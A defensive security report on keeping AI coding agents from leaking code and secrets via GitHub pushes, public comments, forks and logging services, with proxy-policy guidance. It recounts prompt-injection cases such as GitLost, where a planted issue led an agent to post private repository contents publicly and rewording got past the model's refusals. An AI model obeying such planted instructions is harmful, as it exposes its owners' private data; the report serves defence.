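Glow sells security software for developers' computers, and its figures are hard to check. As Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) points out, Glow has not explained how it found or counted the images, or said whether any outsider downloaded them. The laboratory test is stronger evidence of the cause than Glow's count is of the scale.

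GitHub has since removed part of the cause by letting gh attach files to pull requests, issues and comments, starting with version 2.99.0, released on 1 September 2026. According to Mynavi News, this works on GitHub.com and GitHub Enterprise Cloud but not on GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that companies run on their own machines. It also requires write access to the repository. Agents without the new version or write access may still look for somewhere else to upload images.

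Glow also recommends that a company's security team control the setting that lets agents work unattended, instead of leaving it to each developer (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*). Acme's limited token would address the same problem more directly if it were the only GitHub credential the agent could use, because the attempt to create a public repository would fail.

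### GitLost and the public comment

The best-documented case of destination D involves GitHub's agent product, Agentic Workflows. These workflows run a coding agent inside GitHub Actions, where it can sort incoming issues or write tests. *GitLost*, published on 6 July 2026 by Levi of the security company Noma, describes an attack on one such workflow.

The workflow started when someone assigned an issue in a public repository. It read the issue's title and body, could read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones, and could reply with a comment. Noma's researchers wrote an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive and contained instructions for the agent. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched the READMEs of a public repository and a private one, and posted both in a public comment.

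In this scenario, the attacker needs no access to the organisation beyond the ability to open an issue. The model's safeguards blocked some versions of the request, but the researchers got past them by rewording it, so Acme can't rely on the model to refuse.

The test showed that the route works, and it harmed nobody. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma used its own repositories and a workflow deliberately given broad permissions. According to GitHub, the agent's tools can read the current repository and public ones by default, but reading other private repositories requires additional authentication. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) adds that the attack also targeted a third repository, which was public and had no README to take.

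GitHub's *Under the hood* (March 2026) had already warned that an agent under an attacker's influence could hide secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments. It also describes a container for the agent with firewalled internet access and a separate gateway for its tools. In Noma's test, the data left in a comment that the workflow's owner had allowed the agent to post, so a firewall would have had no forbidden host to block.

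An earlier attack had the same structure. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes May 2025 work by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner on GitHub's MCP server, which gives an agent access to GitHub. They planted instructions in a public issue, which led the agent to take private information about the user from other repositories. Willison calls the combination of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta".

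Levi points out in *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* that the agent's permissions covered the whole organisation, while its input came from anyone on the internet. A token limited to the public repository would have stopped this attack because the agent could not have read the private README. Limiting the token would help less with an agent that works on acme/app and can also post in public, because that agent already has the private data.

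#### GitHub's response

Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing and proposed that the documentation warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported in July that GitHub had not added the warning or replied to questions from The Register. Later that month, Callahan (2026) wrote in *GitLost* that GitHub had updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration, but had not issued a security advisory or a public statement. Callahan's article is weak evidence for the change because it appeared on a small news site and doesn't link to a GitHub page that supports the claim.

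The mitigations that Callahan attributes to GitHub are sensible whatever the history. They include limiting each token to one repository, restricting what a workflow can write in public, choosing whose issues the agent will act on, and having a person review the agent's output. Human review again risks approval fatigue, though public comments are rarer than shell commands and easier to judge.

*GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on 28 October 2026. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) describes an agent that has read-only access by default, with separate jobs that have their own permissions to handle its writes. These protections do not cover workflows that grant the agent direct write permission, or custom jobs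 that a team adds. A reviewer at Acme therefore has to read each workflow's configuration, starting with workflows that run on public repositories and can read private ones.

### Why deleting a fork may not delete the leak

Leaked data in a fork may remain readable even after someone discovers the leak and deletes the fork.

Eriksen's *The Fork Awakens* explains that a GitHub repository and all its forks form a network that shares one store of git data. This saves a lot of space, since thousands of forks can contain the same commits. It also means that GitHub can serve a commit under the original repository's address even if the commit exists only in a fork.

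Eriksen, who writes for the security company Aikido, focuses mainly on incoming code. Package managers can install a library straight from GitHub at a particular commit. If an attacker forks a trusted project, adds a hostile commit and persuades someone to reference its hash, the package manager downloads the attacker's code from an address that names the trusted project. GitHub's website displays a warning on such commits, but the interface that package managers use does not flag them. Eriksen says attackers already exploit this missing warning, citing Shai-Hulud as an example.

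An address beginning with /acme/sdk therefore doesn't prove that Acme wrote what GitHub returns. A rule that permits downloads from Acme's paths could let in a commit from a stranger's fork.

Leaked data can also remain available after a fork is deleted. Suppose the agent pushes a commit containing customer records to a developer's fork of acme/sdk. Deleting the fork removes the branch that pointed to the commit, but the commit can remain in the shared store. Truffle Security, a company that searches code for exposed secrets, showed in July 2024 that data from deleted forks could still be read through the original repository. To read a commit this way, someone needs its hash, and hashes appear in pull requests, chat messages and build logs.

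Deleting the original repository doesn't solve this either. If a public repository has public forks, GitHub keeps the fork network and makes one of the forks the new upstream repository.

Git eventually discards commits that no branch or tag leads to, in a process called garbage collection. GitHub relied on this process to clear away data from misrouted pushes, according to its 2016 incident report. But GitHub decides when garbage collection runs on its servers, and a commit survives as long as any fork in the network has a branch that includes it. Acme has to ask GitHub's support staff to remove the remaining references and cached pages, and get the owners of other forks to delete their copies.

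Companies that publish internal software face a variant of the problem. A team may keep a private fork of a tool for its own features and later make the original repository public. Truffle Security found that commits made in the private fork before the change could become readable through the public repository. Publishing the tool as a new repository, with no fork relationship to the private one, avoids this because the two don't share stored commits.

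A repository that an agent creates from scratch is simpler to clean up. It belongs to no fork network, so deleting it removes GitHub's copy, although other people may have cloned it. If the repository is in an employee's account, Acme can delete it with the employee's help. Glow also advises checking former employees' accounts, and looking through releases and gists (short files that GitHub hosts outside any repository) because images there don't appear in a repository's file list.

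Acme can't delete a repository in a stranger's account. It can report a public one to GitHub, but if the attacker has made it private, Acme may not know there is anything to report. Acme needs to replace any credentials in the leaked commits before it starts this cleanup, because an attacker who has copied them can keep using them after every copy on GitHub is gone.

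## Restricting git traffic to named repositories

Acme can't recall code from a stranger's repository, so its proxy has to refuse the push before GitHub receives it. A path rule can do this whichever credential the push uses. Setting one up takes six steps:

1. Start read-only. The agent can fetch code and read GitHub's API, and anything else it needs appears as a refused request.
2. Terminate TLS for github.com and api.github.com, and make sure the proxy blocks unmatched requests instead of only logging them.
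3. Permit fetches from acme/app and from any other repository the build needs.
4. Permit git-receive-pack, the request that delivers a push, for acme/app alone.
5. Write the same limits for GitHub's REST API, which can change files without using git at all.
6. Close SSH and the other git hosts, which these path rules don't cover.

### NVIDIA's policy for one repository

NVIDIA's tutorial *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* contains a complete policy of this kind for its OpenShell agent sandbox. The tutorial starts with OpenShell's default policy, which lets git fetch from any repository on github.com but not push, according to NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*. Claude Code tries to add a file through GitHub's API, and the proxy blocks the request. The user then gives the denial message to a second coding agent outside the sandbox, and that agent drafts a wider policy for the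 user to review.

Acme should copy the denial from the proxy's log. The tutorial suggests copying it from the sandboxed agent's reply, but a hijacked agent could invent a denial for a repository that Acme never meant to permit.

An OpenShell policy consists of named blocks, each listing some hosts and the programs that may contact them. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* explains that a connection needs a matching host and program in the same block. With Acme's names filled in, the two GitHub blocks contain these rules:

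| Block | Host | Permitted request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| github_git | github.com | GET `/acme/app.git/info/refs*` | List references before a fetch or push |
| github_git | github.com | POST `/acme/app.git/git-upload-pack` | Fetch |
| github_git | github.com | POST `/acme/app.git/git-receive-pack` | Push |
| github_api | api.github.com | Any method on `/repos/acme/app/**` | Use the REST API |
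| github_api | api.github.com | All GraphQL queries and three kinds of GraphQL write | Use GitHub's other API |

Both blocks set enforcement to "enforce", which is easy to overlook. The default is "audit", according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, and in that mode the proxy logs a violation but still forwards the request. NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode to learn what the agent needs, but Acme should do that with a repository whose loss would do little harm. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* omits the setting from its example of read-only access to npm, so if someone copies the example, the proxy may only log an upload they expected it to block.

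The git rules apply to the git program and limit fetches as well as pushes. Limiting fetches is useful because the tutorial uses a classic GitHub token that covers every private repository its owner can reach. If Acme's build fetches a library from another repository, that repository needs its own pair of fetch rules but no push rule.

All three paths include the ending ".git". GitHub also serves repositories at addresses without that ending, and git uses whichever address the developer configured. The proxy would block traffic from a working copy cloned from the shorter address, so Acme has to correct the remote or add a second set of paths.

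**The REST rule** blocks requests to create a repository or a gist, because they use paths outside `/repos/acme/app/`. But it allows any method under that path, which includes changes to many of the repository's settings, such as its list of collaborators. An agent with an administrator's token could give an outsider access to acme/app, and the outsider could then read the code without the agent copying it anywhere. Acme should permit only the parts of the API that the agent uses, such as pull requests.

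Acme could also add deny rules, which override allow rules in OpenShell. NVIDIA's examples stop an agent from submitting pull-request reviews and changing branch protection or rulesets, which are GitHub's settings for who may change which branches. The ruleset example matches only the address of the full list of rulesets, so Acme would need a longer pattern to protect existing rulesets.

NVIDIA's documentation is also inconsistent about wildcards. *Customize Sandbox Policies* says `*` matches one path segment, the part between two slashes, while the September 2026 edition of the NVIDIA schema says it can cross slashes. One of NVIDIA's examples permits POST requests to `/repos/*/issues`, but GitHub's real paths have both an owner and a repository where the `*` is. The rule therefore matches no repository's issues if `*` covers only one segment, but permits posting issues to every repository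 on GitHub if it can cross slashes. Acme can avoid the problem by writing out the owner and repository.

Applied to the four destinations from the previous section, the two blocks have these effects:

| Destination | Git push | REST API | GraphQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: acme/app | Allowed | Allowed | Issues and comments allowed |
| B: the developer's account | Refused | Refused, except for forking acme/app | Issues and comments allowed |
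| C: the attacker's account | Refused | Refused | Issues and comments allowed |
| D: a public issue or pull request | Doesn't apply | Refused outside acme/app | Issues and comments allowed |

"Allowed" here means only that the proxy forwards the request, and GitHub still checks the credential.

### The package-manager block

Below the two GitHub blocks, a block named "pypi" lets Python programs install packages. It lists six hosts, including github.com and api.github.com, and none of them has a path rule or a `protocol` setting. A colleague who read only the GitHub blocks might miss this and approve the policy after narrowing the API rules.

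NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* for May 2026, the same month as this version of the policy, says that the proxy uses TCP passthrough when `protocol` is omitted. It checks the host, port and program, then relays the connection without checking the requests inside it. NVIDIA warns that an agent can send any data through such a connection.

Any Python program in the sandbox can therefore push to any GitHub repository that its credential allows and use the whole API, so this one block reopens all four destinations. The program doesn't need git, because a push over HTTPS is a series of ordinary web requests.

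NVIDIA says the pypi block is identical to the one in the default policy, so the supposedly read-only starting point was never read-only for Python. The summary beside the policy says the git block denies all operations on unlisted repositories, but this is true only of the git program, not of the sandbox as a whole.

The GitHub entries are probably there because uv, one of the permitted installers, downloads Python builds from GitHub. Downloads don't need write access. Acme can delete the two entries and see what breaks, or give them a read-only rule with enforcement switched on.

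NVIDIA's September 2026 schema for OpenShell now requires an endpoint to use an inspected protocol when OpenShell supplies the credential, unless someone explicitly opts out. This protects Acme's own token from being sent through an uninspected connection. It helps less in a sandbox with no GitHub credential attached, where an attacker can still supply a token.

The same pattern appears in another NVIDIA preset, for a coding agent called Deep Agents Code. This preset gives git, the agent and Python full access to github.com and api.github.com, but restricts raw.githubusercontent.com, which only serves files, to GET and HEAD requests.

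A program's access to a host depends on every policy block that names both, so a strict rule in one block gives no protection if another allows unrestricted access. Acme should search the policy for each git host, read every match, and check whether any wildcard also covers the host. The search has to cover the running sandbox's policy, because OpenShell adds a host to it when an operator approves a blocked request.

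### Why path rules don't work on GraphQL

GraphQL is a query language for APIs. In GitHub's REST API, the URL includes the repository name, but every GraphQL request goes to api.github.com/graphql. The request body specifies whether to read or write, which function to call, and which repository or issue to act on, so a rule that permits this path permits both reads and writes to any repository.

The April 2026 edition of NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* gave a policy that allowed any POST request to `/graphql`, which covered every write function GitHub offers there, including creating a repository. Its summary nevertheless said the policy denied API access to unlisted repositories.

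By May, NVIDIA had replaced the path rule with a filter that reads the request body. The filter distinguishes queries, which read data, from mutations, which write it, and checks the root fields, the top-level functions that a request calls. The new policy permits all queries but only three mutations: createIssue, updateIssue and addComment. The proxy refuses any request that combines a permitted function with a forbidden one. It also refuses requests that contain only a stored query's hash, which doesn't show what the query does, unless an administrator has registered that query.

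This is an improvement, since an agent can no longer create a public repository through GraphQL under the github_api block. However, OpenShell's GraphQL rules cannot match arguments, and the repository is an argument, so the proxy treats an issue in acme/app the same as an issue in stranger/notes. Even a filter that read arguments would need to look up the repository, because GitHub's mutations usually identify their target by an opaque ID.

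OpenShell can also match an operation's name, but this doesn't protect against a hostile program, because whoever writes the request chooses the name. If a rule blocks names beginning with "Admin", a program can avoid it by using a different name.

Anthropic says the GitHub proxy for its cloud sessions rejects every request to the GraphQL endpoint, whichever credential the request carries, with an error message that points to the REST API. This breaks common gh commands, including those for pull requests and issues, and makes GraphQL-only features such as GitHub's current Projects API unavailable.

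OpenShell's filter keeps more of gh working, while Anthropic's refusal applies the repository limit to the whole API. The refusal is safer for an agent with private code, and most of what the agent loses is available through REST. If Acme needs GraphQL for reading, it can keep the queries, remove the three mutations and use a narrow token to limit what the agent reads.

### Anthropic's GitHub proxy

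In Anthropic's cloud environments, the customer doesn't write the GitHub rules. Anthropic's GitHub proxy applies its own when it swaps the session's limited credential for the user's real token. The current documentation from Anthropic describes what the proxy permits:

| Request | What the proxy does |
|---|---|
| REST API request for a repository attached to the session | Forwards it |
| REST API request for any other repository | Refuses it |
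| Download of a source archive from an unattached repository, even a public one | Refuses it |
| Push that updates a branch | Doesn't restrict which branch |
| Push that deletes a branch | Refuses it |
| Push of anything other than a branch, such as a tag | Refuses it |
| GraphQL request | Refuses it |

A tag is a permanent name for a commit, and many projects publish a release automatically when someone pushes a tag. Blocking tag pushes therefore also keeps the agent from triggering a release.

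The proxy's handling of branches has changed since Anthropic introduced it. In October 2025, Anthropic said the proxy checked, for example, that a session pushed only to its configured branch. The current documentation says the proxy doesn't limit which branches a push can update and tells customers to use GitHub's branch protection or rulesets. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. A company that set up its repositories around the 2025 description may now have an unprotected main branch.

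According to the 2025 post, the proxy also validated repository destinations. The current documentation describes the repository limit for API requests and source archives but doesn't explicitly mention git pushes. The limited credential may well enforce the same limit on pushes. Acme can test this by trying to push to another of its own repositories that isn't attached to the session.

The proxy uses the developer's real token, so GitHub also applies any exemptions the developer has. SpecterOps' *Mitigating Controls*, which reports the security company's tests on live GitHub repositories, found that administrators can push to a branch despite a rule restricting who may push there, even when GitHub's option to enforce rules for administrators is on. That option does apply to required pull-request reviews, so Acme should require reviews on its main branch and switch the option on.

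### SSH and other git hosts

Git over SSH has no URL path to check, so Acme has to block it entirely. OpenShell blocks it by default because it refuses any host and port that no rule permits, and the published policy lists GitHub only on port 443. GitHub also accepts SSH on port 443 at ssh.github.com, so Acme needs to keep that hostname off the allowlist and avoid any wildcard or subdomain rule that includes it.

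A rule that covers only GitHub doesn't restrict traffic to other git hosts. Anthropic's default allowlist includes gitlab.com, bitbucket.org, sourceforge.net and Microsoft's dev.azure.com, which all host customers' git repositories. Anthropic's GitHub proxy doesn't handle traffic to these services, and the session's allowlist checks only their domains. The list also includes gist.github.com, where each gist is a git repository, and Anthropic's description of the proxy doesn't mention gists. If Acme keeps all its code on GitHub, these entries are another reason to replace the default list.

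### Build jobs that a permitted push can start

After these changes, the agent can push only to acme/app, but a workflow file in a push can still start a job outside the sandbox. According to SpecterOps, pushing the file to a new branch is enough, and the job can even use secrets shared across the organisation. Required reviews don't prevent this because they control what gets merged, and the job runs before any merge.

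SpecterOps tested five combinations of branch protection settings against this attack. The two that blocked it both restricted pushes and blocked the creation of branches matching `*`. Blocking creation alone failed because GitHub accepted the setting but silently switched it off. GitHub's `*` doesn't match a slash, so branch names such as `agent/fix-login` need a separate pattern.

This control does little for a coding agent, which needs at least one branch it can push to without review. A workflow file on that branch can start a job just as it would on a new branch, so Acme has to protect the workflow files themselves. GitHub rejects changes to these files from a token without a separate workflow permission, so the agent's token should not have that permission. On paid plans, GitHub's rulesets can also block pushes that change files under a chosen path, such as the workflow directory.

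Existing workflows are still a risk. A test job runs the project's tests, which the agent may have written. Hostile code in one of those tests runs on the build machine without any change to a workflow file.

Jobs started by agent branches should therefore receive no secrets. Acme can move its secrets from the repository and organisation settings into a GitHub environment, which is a named set of secrets with rules about which branches may use it. If only the main branch can use the environment, the agent's code must pass review before it runs with those secrets. The job's automatic GitHub token should also be read-only.

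Removing the secrets doesn't protect the source code, because the job has a copy of acme/app to test. The job needs its own egress allowlist, reviewed as strictly as the agent's. If Acme can't restrict a job's network access, it should require a person to start that job on agent branches.

### What the agent may publish

Path rules can't reliably block destination D, because the path doesn't show who can read a repository. If Acme's agent also maintains the public library at acme/sdk, the policy has to permit that path, and anything the agent pushes or posts there is public. A rule that permits a private repository also still permits it if someone later makes the repository public.

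GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product attacked in GitLost, limits this with "safe outputs". According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, the workflow's author lists the kinds of write the workflow may make, such as creating an issue or adding a comment. The read-only agent only proposes these writes, and a separate job validates each one before carrying it out. In strict mode, GitHub refuses to compile a workflow that gives the agent direct permission to write code, issues or pull requests.

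An AI model also checks the output for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code changes. It may catch an access key, but text from a private README, like the one posted in GitLost, can look like a normal reply. A list of permitted outputs controls the kinds of output the agent can publish, but has much less control over their content.

Acme is better off splitting the work between two agents. The agent that reads acme/app should have no public outputs, and the other, with no access to private repositories, can answer issues on acme/sdk. If one agent has to do both, a person should read each public post before it appears. GitHub's manual approval setting isn't enough, because GitHub describes it as approval before the workflow runs, when the agent hasn't written anything yet.

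### What TLS termination costs

For path rules to work, programs in the sandbox have to trust the proxy's certificates. OpenShell creates a new certificate authority for each sandbox and uses six environment variables to point common tools, including Node.js, curl and git, to it. Java normally keeps its own list of trusted authorities, so it may reject the proxy until someone adds the new authority to that list. Programs that accept only one particular certificate won't work through the proxy.

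The inspection itself causes other failures. OpenShell rejects URL paths that contain an encoded slash unless a setting permits them, and npm uses such paths for packages published under an organisation's name. Inspection also causes problems for connections that require a client certificate, so NVIDIA provides an option to skip TLS termination for them. This option disables path rules for that host, so Acme should never use it for a git service.

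The proxy can also read everything it decrypts. Under NVIDIA's policy, that includes Acme's source code, its GitHub token and the agent's conversation with the model, because the policy also inspects traffic to Anthropic's API. Anyone who takes over the proxy gets all of this, so it should run outside the sandbox, under an account that few people can use. Its logs should record each request's method, path and decision, but not its headers or body. In Anthropic's cloud environments, Anthropic runs both the GitHub proxy and the virtual machine that holds the code, so the proxy adds little to what Acme already has to trust Anthropic with.

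## Narrowing logging and telemetry endpoints

Acme's sandbox also permits a logging service, which collects the application's error reports. A git push has the repository's name in its URL path, so a proxy can check where the push is going. Most requests to a logging service don't include the name of the account that will receive them, so Acme can't check their destination with path rules like the ones it wrote for GitHub.

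### How an event reaches a project

When Acme's application fails, a library inside it creates a record, called an event, of the error message, the time and details such as the application's version. The library sends the event to the provider with an ingest key. The provider stores the event in the project that the key belongs to, where the project's owner and anyone the owner has invited can read it.

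The key usually allows sending but not reading. Sentry, a widely used error-tracking service, puts it in an address called a Data Source Name, or DSN, which also contains a hostname and a project number. Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)* says a DSN is safe to publish because it only lets people submit events. The same limit helps an attacker who puts their own DSN in a malicious package, because if Acme's security team finds the DSN, they can't use it to see which of Acme's files were stolen.

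Providers differ in whether the hostname identifies the customer:

| Provider | Host that receives events | What selects the account |
|---|---|---|
| Datadog | One per Datadog site, shared by that site's customers | API key in a header |
| Honeycomb | `api.honeycomb.io`, or `api.eu1.honeycomb.io` in Europe, both shared | Ingest key in a header |
| Sentry, older DSNs | `sentry.io`, shared | Public key and project number |
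| Sentry, newer DSNs | `o<number>.ingest.sentry.io`, one per organisation | Public key and project number |

**Datadog** runs separate regional installations, which it calls sites. Datadog's *Send logs* lists nine, each with its own hostname for logs but the same path, `/api/v2/logs`. Customers on the same site therefore send their logs to the same URL.

The default allowlist for Anthropic's cloud environments includes `*.datadoghq.com` and `*.datadoghq.eu`, which cover the log hosts of seven of Datadog's nine sites. The other two are US government sites. A customer only has to send logs to the site that holds its account, so these wildcards permit at least six log hosts that it doesn't need.

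**Honeycomb** is on the same default list. Each of its URLs contains the name of a dataset, a collection of related events, but different customers can use the same name. A path rule that allows "app-errors" would therefore allow events to reach any customer's dataset with that name. The ingest key determines which dataset receives the event, because Honeycomb ties each key to one environment within one customer's team.

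**Sentry** is the only one of the three that offers a hostname for each customer. Sentry's *Organization Subdomains in DSNs* says the main reasons for the change were better traffic routing, rate limiting and abuse prevention, and that some users also wanted a specific address to put on an allowlist.

### A stranger's ingest key

Suppose an attacker opens an account with Acme's logging provider and puts that account's ingest key in a malicious dependency. The dependency reads a file in Acme's sandbox and sends the contents as an error report. The host is on the allowlist and the key is valid, so the provider stores the report in the attacker's project.

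Sending data to an attacker's account on an allowed logging service is like pushing it to an attacker-controlled fork, but a proxy has less information to distinguish it from legitimate traffic. On Datadog, a stolen file and a genuine error report go to the same URL and get the same empty acceptance message. The requests differ only in their API key and content. Acme's own Datadog account has no record of the stolen file because the event never reaches it.

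The idea predates coding agents. Wallarm, a web application security company, described it for malicious code in web pages. The attacker registers a Sentry or Datadog account, then adds that provider's ordinary monitoring library to a hacked page, along with their own code. That code intercepts server responses to the page, including customers' personal data, and uses the library to send them to the attacker's account. In the browser's network log, the traffic looks like routine error reporting.

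Wallarm's article is undated, but its sample code loads version 3 of Datadog's browser library, which is several versions old. The article explains how such an attack could work but names no victim. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, later observed real attacks involving related services, in which criminals used malicious JavaScript that abused popular survey sites and web chat APIs to steal sensitive information. That supports the general pattern, but neither source documents a theft through a logging service.

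Wallarm also recommends that providers confirm which website a customer owns and accept events only from that site. This could help with web pages, because the browser reports the page's origin and the page's code can't change it. It would do little for Acme, because a program running in a sandbox can report any origin.

### Logs that outsiders can read

Data can also leak through a log that belongs to the right account. In March 2025, attackers took over tj-actions/changed-files, a reusable step for GitHub Actions that lists the files changed in a commit. More than 23,000 repositories used it. The attackers redirected its version tags to a malicious commit, so workflows that referenced those tags ran the malicious code on 14 and 15 March.

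The code searched the build machine's memory for secrets and printed them in the job's log. Anyone signed in to GitHub can read the build logs of a public repository, so the attackers didn't need a server or an account to receive the data. Far fewer repositories leaked secrets than were at risk. The security company Endor Labs counted 218 that did, and most exposed only short-lived GitHub tokens.

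An egress allowlist could have stopped this attack, but only because the hostile code downloaded its memory-reading script from a GitHub gist. A list without the host that serves gists would have blocked the download. StepSecurity noticed the compromise because build jobs began contacting that host. If the attackers had included the script in their commit, the job would have made no unusual connections, because the build machine must send its log to GitHub anyway.

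Acme's open-source library, acme/sdk, has public build logs, so its jobs should run without long-lived secrets, as the jobs for agent branches already do. They should also name each third-party action by its full commit hash instead of a version tag. A hash always refers to the same code, so a workflow that already used the hash of a clean version would not have picked up the hostile one. If a secret appears in a log, Acme should replace the secret and delete the log.

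Alerts can expose data from a private error-tracking project to people who aren't members of it. Honeycomb can send alerts by email, to Slack and Microsoft Teams, or to a webhook (a web address that receives automatic messages). If an alert sent to a chat channel includes text from an event, everyone in the channel can read that text. Acme should check where its alerts go before it lets an agent write free text into them.

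An ingest key is the only kind of Honeycomb key that belongs in a sandbox, because it can't run queries or change who receives alerts. Configuration keys can have permission to do either. A hostile program with such a key could read Acme's existing telemetry, or it could add an outside address to the alert recipients, and Honeycomb's own servers would then send the data there.

Public ingest keys also create a prompt injection risk. Sentry acknowledges that anyone with a DSN can send events containing whatever they want, so an agent that reads Acme's error reports to fix bugs may be reading instructions planted by an outsider.

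### Switching telemetry off

Acme should first ask whether anything in the sandbox needs to send telemetry. The coding agent may be sending data about its own operation to its maker, and Acme's application may be sending error reports whenever the agent runs it.

Claude Code doesn't need a logging service to work. According to an August 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code sent error reports to Sentry and usage measurements to Statsig, and had a setting to turn off each one. Anthropic's *Enterprise network configuration* includes neither company in its list of required hosts and describes the telemetry as optional, although it is on by default. A single setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC`, turns off both telemetry and error reporting, according to Anthropic's *Development containers*.

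This setting controls only what Claude Code sends. Any other program in the sandbox can still contact Sentry if the firewall permits it, so Acme also has to remove the host from the allowlist.

Acme may have such an entry without having chosen it. Anthropic publishes an example development container, an environment for running Claude Code, with a firewall script that blocks all but a short list of domains. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* lists sentry.io among the allowed domains. A team that copied the script should check its copy for that entry, since a change to Anthropic's example won't update it.

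The copied script also needs protection because it is in the project's repository, and Anthropic notes that Claude can modify any file in the workspace it shares with the developer's computer. A hijacked agent could put the entry back in the allowlist, and the change would take effect the next time someone rebuilt the container. Acme should require a person to review changes to the script's directory, or enforce the allowlist somewhere the agent can't edit.

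NVIDIA's sandbox has a narrower default. A preview version of its policy let Claude Code reach Sentry, but NVIDIA tied that permission to named programs, so an unrelated script could not use it. This limits which programs can send an event, but the proxy still doesn't check which project the event is for.

Acme can easily stop its application from sending data to Sentry by starting it without a DSN, since Sentry says its libraries then send nothing. The libraries may also read a DSN from the `SENTRY_DSN` environment variable, so Acme should leave that unset in the sandbox too. The agent loses little, because it can read errors directly from the test output. Hosted error reports are mainly useful for failures on customers' machines, where nobody is watching.

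Some companies want telemetry from the agent itself, to see how their developers use it. In Anthropic's cloud environments, they configure its export with variables whose names start with `OTEL_`, after the OpenTelemetry standard. Anthropic says Claude Code doesn't pass these variables to the commands it runs. This makes it harder for a hostile command to steal the ingest key, but the command can still use a key supplied by the attacker.

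### Using a hostname for one customer

If telemetry has to stay on and the provider is Sentry, Acme can permit its own organisation's hostname, such as `o42.ingest.sentry.io`, and nothing else at Sentry. This takes much less work than a path rule because it doesn't require decrypting traffic. Acme should check three things before relying on it.

The allowlist must not contain `sentry.io` or a wildcard such as `*.ingest.sentry.io`. Older DSNs that use the shared hostname remain valid, so leaving `sentry.io` on the list would let data reach strangers' projects. If Acme's own application still has an old DSN, someone has to replace it with the new one from the project's settings.

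The firewall must also check hostnames. When Sentry introduced the new hostnames, it said its servers still used the same IP ranges. Anthropic's example firewall works on IP addresses, as Formal points out, so replacing `sentry.io` with Acme's hostname in its allowlist may permit much the same servers as before. Datadog's static IP addresses don't identify a customer either.

Finally, Acme needs to know whether Sentry rejects an event sent to one organisation's hostname with another organisation's key. Sentry's explanation of DSNs doesn't cover this case. Acme can test it by creating two organisations of its own and sending a harmless event to the first one's hostname with the second one's key. If Sentry accepts the event, the hostname rule isn't enough.

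Datadog and Honeycomb don't offer this option for the hosts in the table, so a proxy has to decrypt the request and check the key. A reviewer may also need to confirm that a key in a configuration file belongs to Acme. Honeycomb has an API endpoint for this, which reports the key's team and environment.

The proxy can also replace the key instead of checking it. Formal, which sells a proxy for this kind of work, shows a short program that overwrites the key on every request to Anthropic's model API. If Acme's proxy did the same for Datadog's key header, an event sent with a stranger's key would go to Acme's project.

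### Sending events to a local collector

A collector gives Acme more control than a rule on a proxy. It is a small server, run by Acme outside the sandbox, that receives events from the application and passes them to the provider. The work goes in this order:

1. The application sends an event to the collector, with no ingest key.
2. The collector checks the event against a fixed set of fields and drops everything else.
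3. It writes a new request, adds Acme's ingest key and sends it to the provider.

The sandbox's allowlist then contains the collector's address and port but no logging provider. A key from another account has no effect because the collector discards any key it receives. Acme's key also stays out of the sandbox.

Having the collector write a new request is safer than having it edit the original. Datadog accepts tags in the URL as well as in the body, so a filter that checks only the body can miss them. Datadog also recommends compressing logs, so the collector has to decompress each event before checking its fields. It should refuse any event it can't read.

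Datadog's log format has five named fields, and customers can add more. For Acme's error reports, the collector could treat them like this:

| Field | What it holds | Acme's rule |
|---|---|---|
| `service` | Name of the application | Must be on Acme's list |
| `ddsource` | Technology that produced the log | Collector sets it |
| `hostname` | Machine that produced the log | Collector sets it |
| `ddtags` | Labels such as environment and version | Known labels and values only |
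| `message` | Text of the log | An error code from a list, or at most 200 characters |
| Anything else | Extra attributes | Dropped |

The message field is the hardest to restrict. Error messages are useful because they contain details nobody predicted, such as the input that caused a crash, but those details can include customer data or a password. A list of error codes is much safer but gives developers less information. Acme can keep the full report in a file inside the sandbox and send only the code. Since the collector already fixes the destination, the field rules mainly keep sensitive data from contractors with access to the project and from people in a chat channel that receives its alerts.

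Many companies already run something close to this. Datadog's Agent, which customers install on their own machines, holds the ingest key and forwards logs, traces and measurements. Moving the Agent out of the sandbox also shortens the sandbox's allowlist, because the Agent connects to many hosts. Datadog's *Network Traffic* asks customers to allow a wildcard for some of them, because their hostnames include the Agent's version number.

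The Agent fixes which account receives the data, but it doesn't filter the data. Datadog warns that an untrusted person with access to the Agent could write traces and metrics to the customer's account, or learn about the customer's configuration and services. The Agent listens on separate ports for traces, metrics, debugging and its own controls. A firewall should let the sandbox reach only the port the application uses. Acme still has to apply its field rules before data reaches the Agent.

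Someone at Acme has to maintain the collector and update its field list when the application changes. That is reasonable for a company with many sandboxes, but for a single agent that only runs tests, switching telemetry off is safer and takes less work.

### What a rate limit can do

A rate limit looks like a simpler alternative. If Acme's proxy lets a sandbox send one event a minute, or 1,440 a day, the provider's maximum sizes determine how much data the sandbox can send each day. The last column assumes that Acme's compressed source code is 50 MB and ignores the small overhead of packing it into events.

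| What the sandbox may send each minute | Largest size | Most data in a day | Time to send 50 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Datadog request containing several logs | 5 MB | 7.2 GB | 10 minutes |
| One Datadog log | 1 MB | 1.44 GB | 50 minutes |
| One Honeycomb text field | 64 KB | 92 MB | 13 hours |
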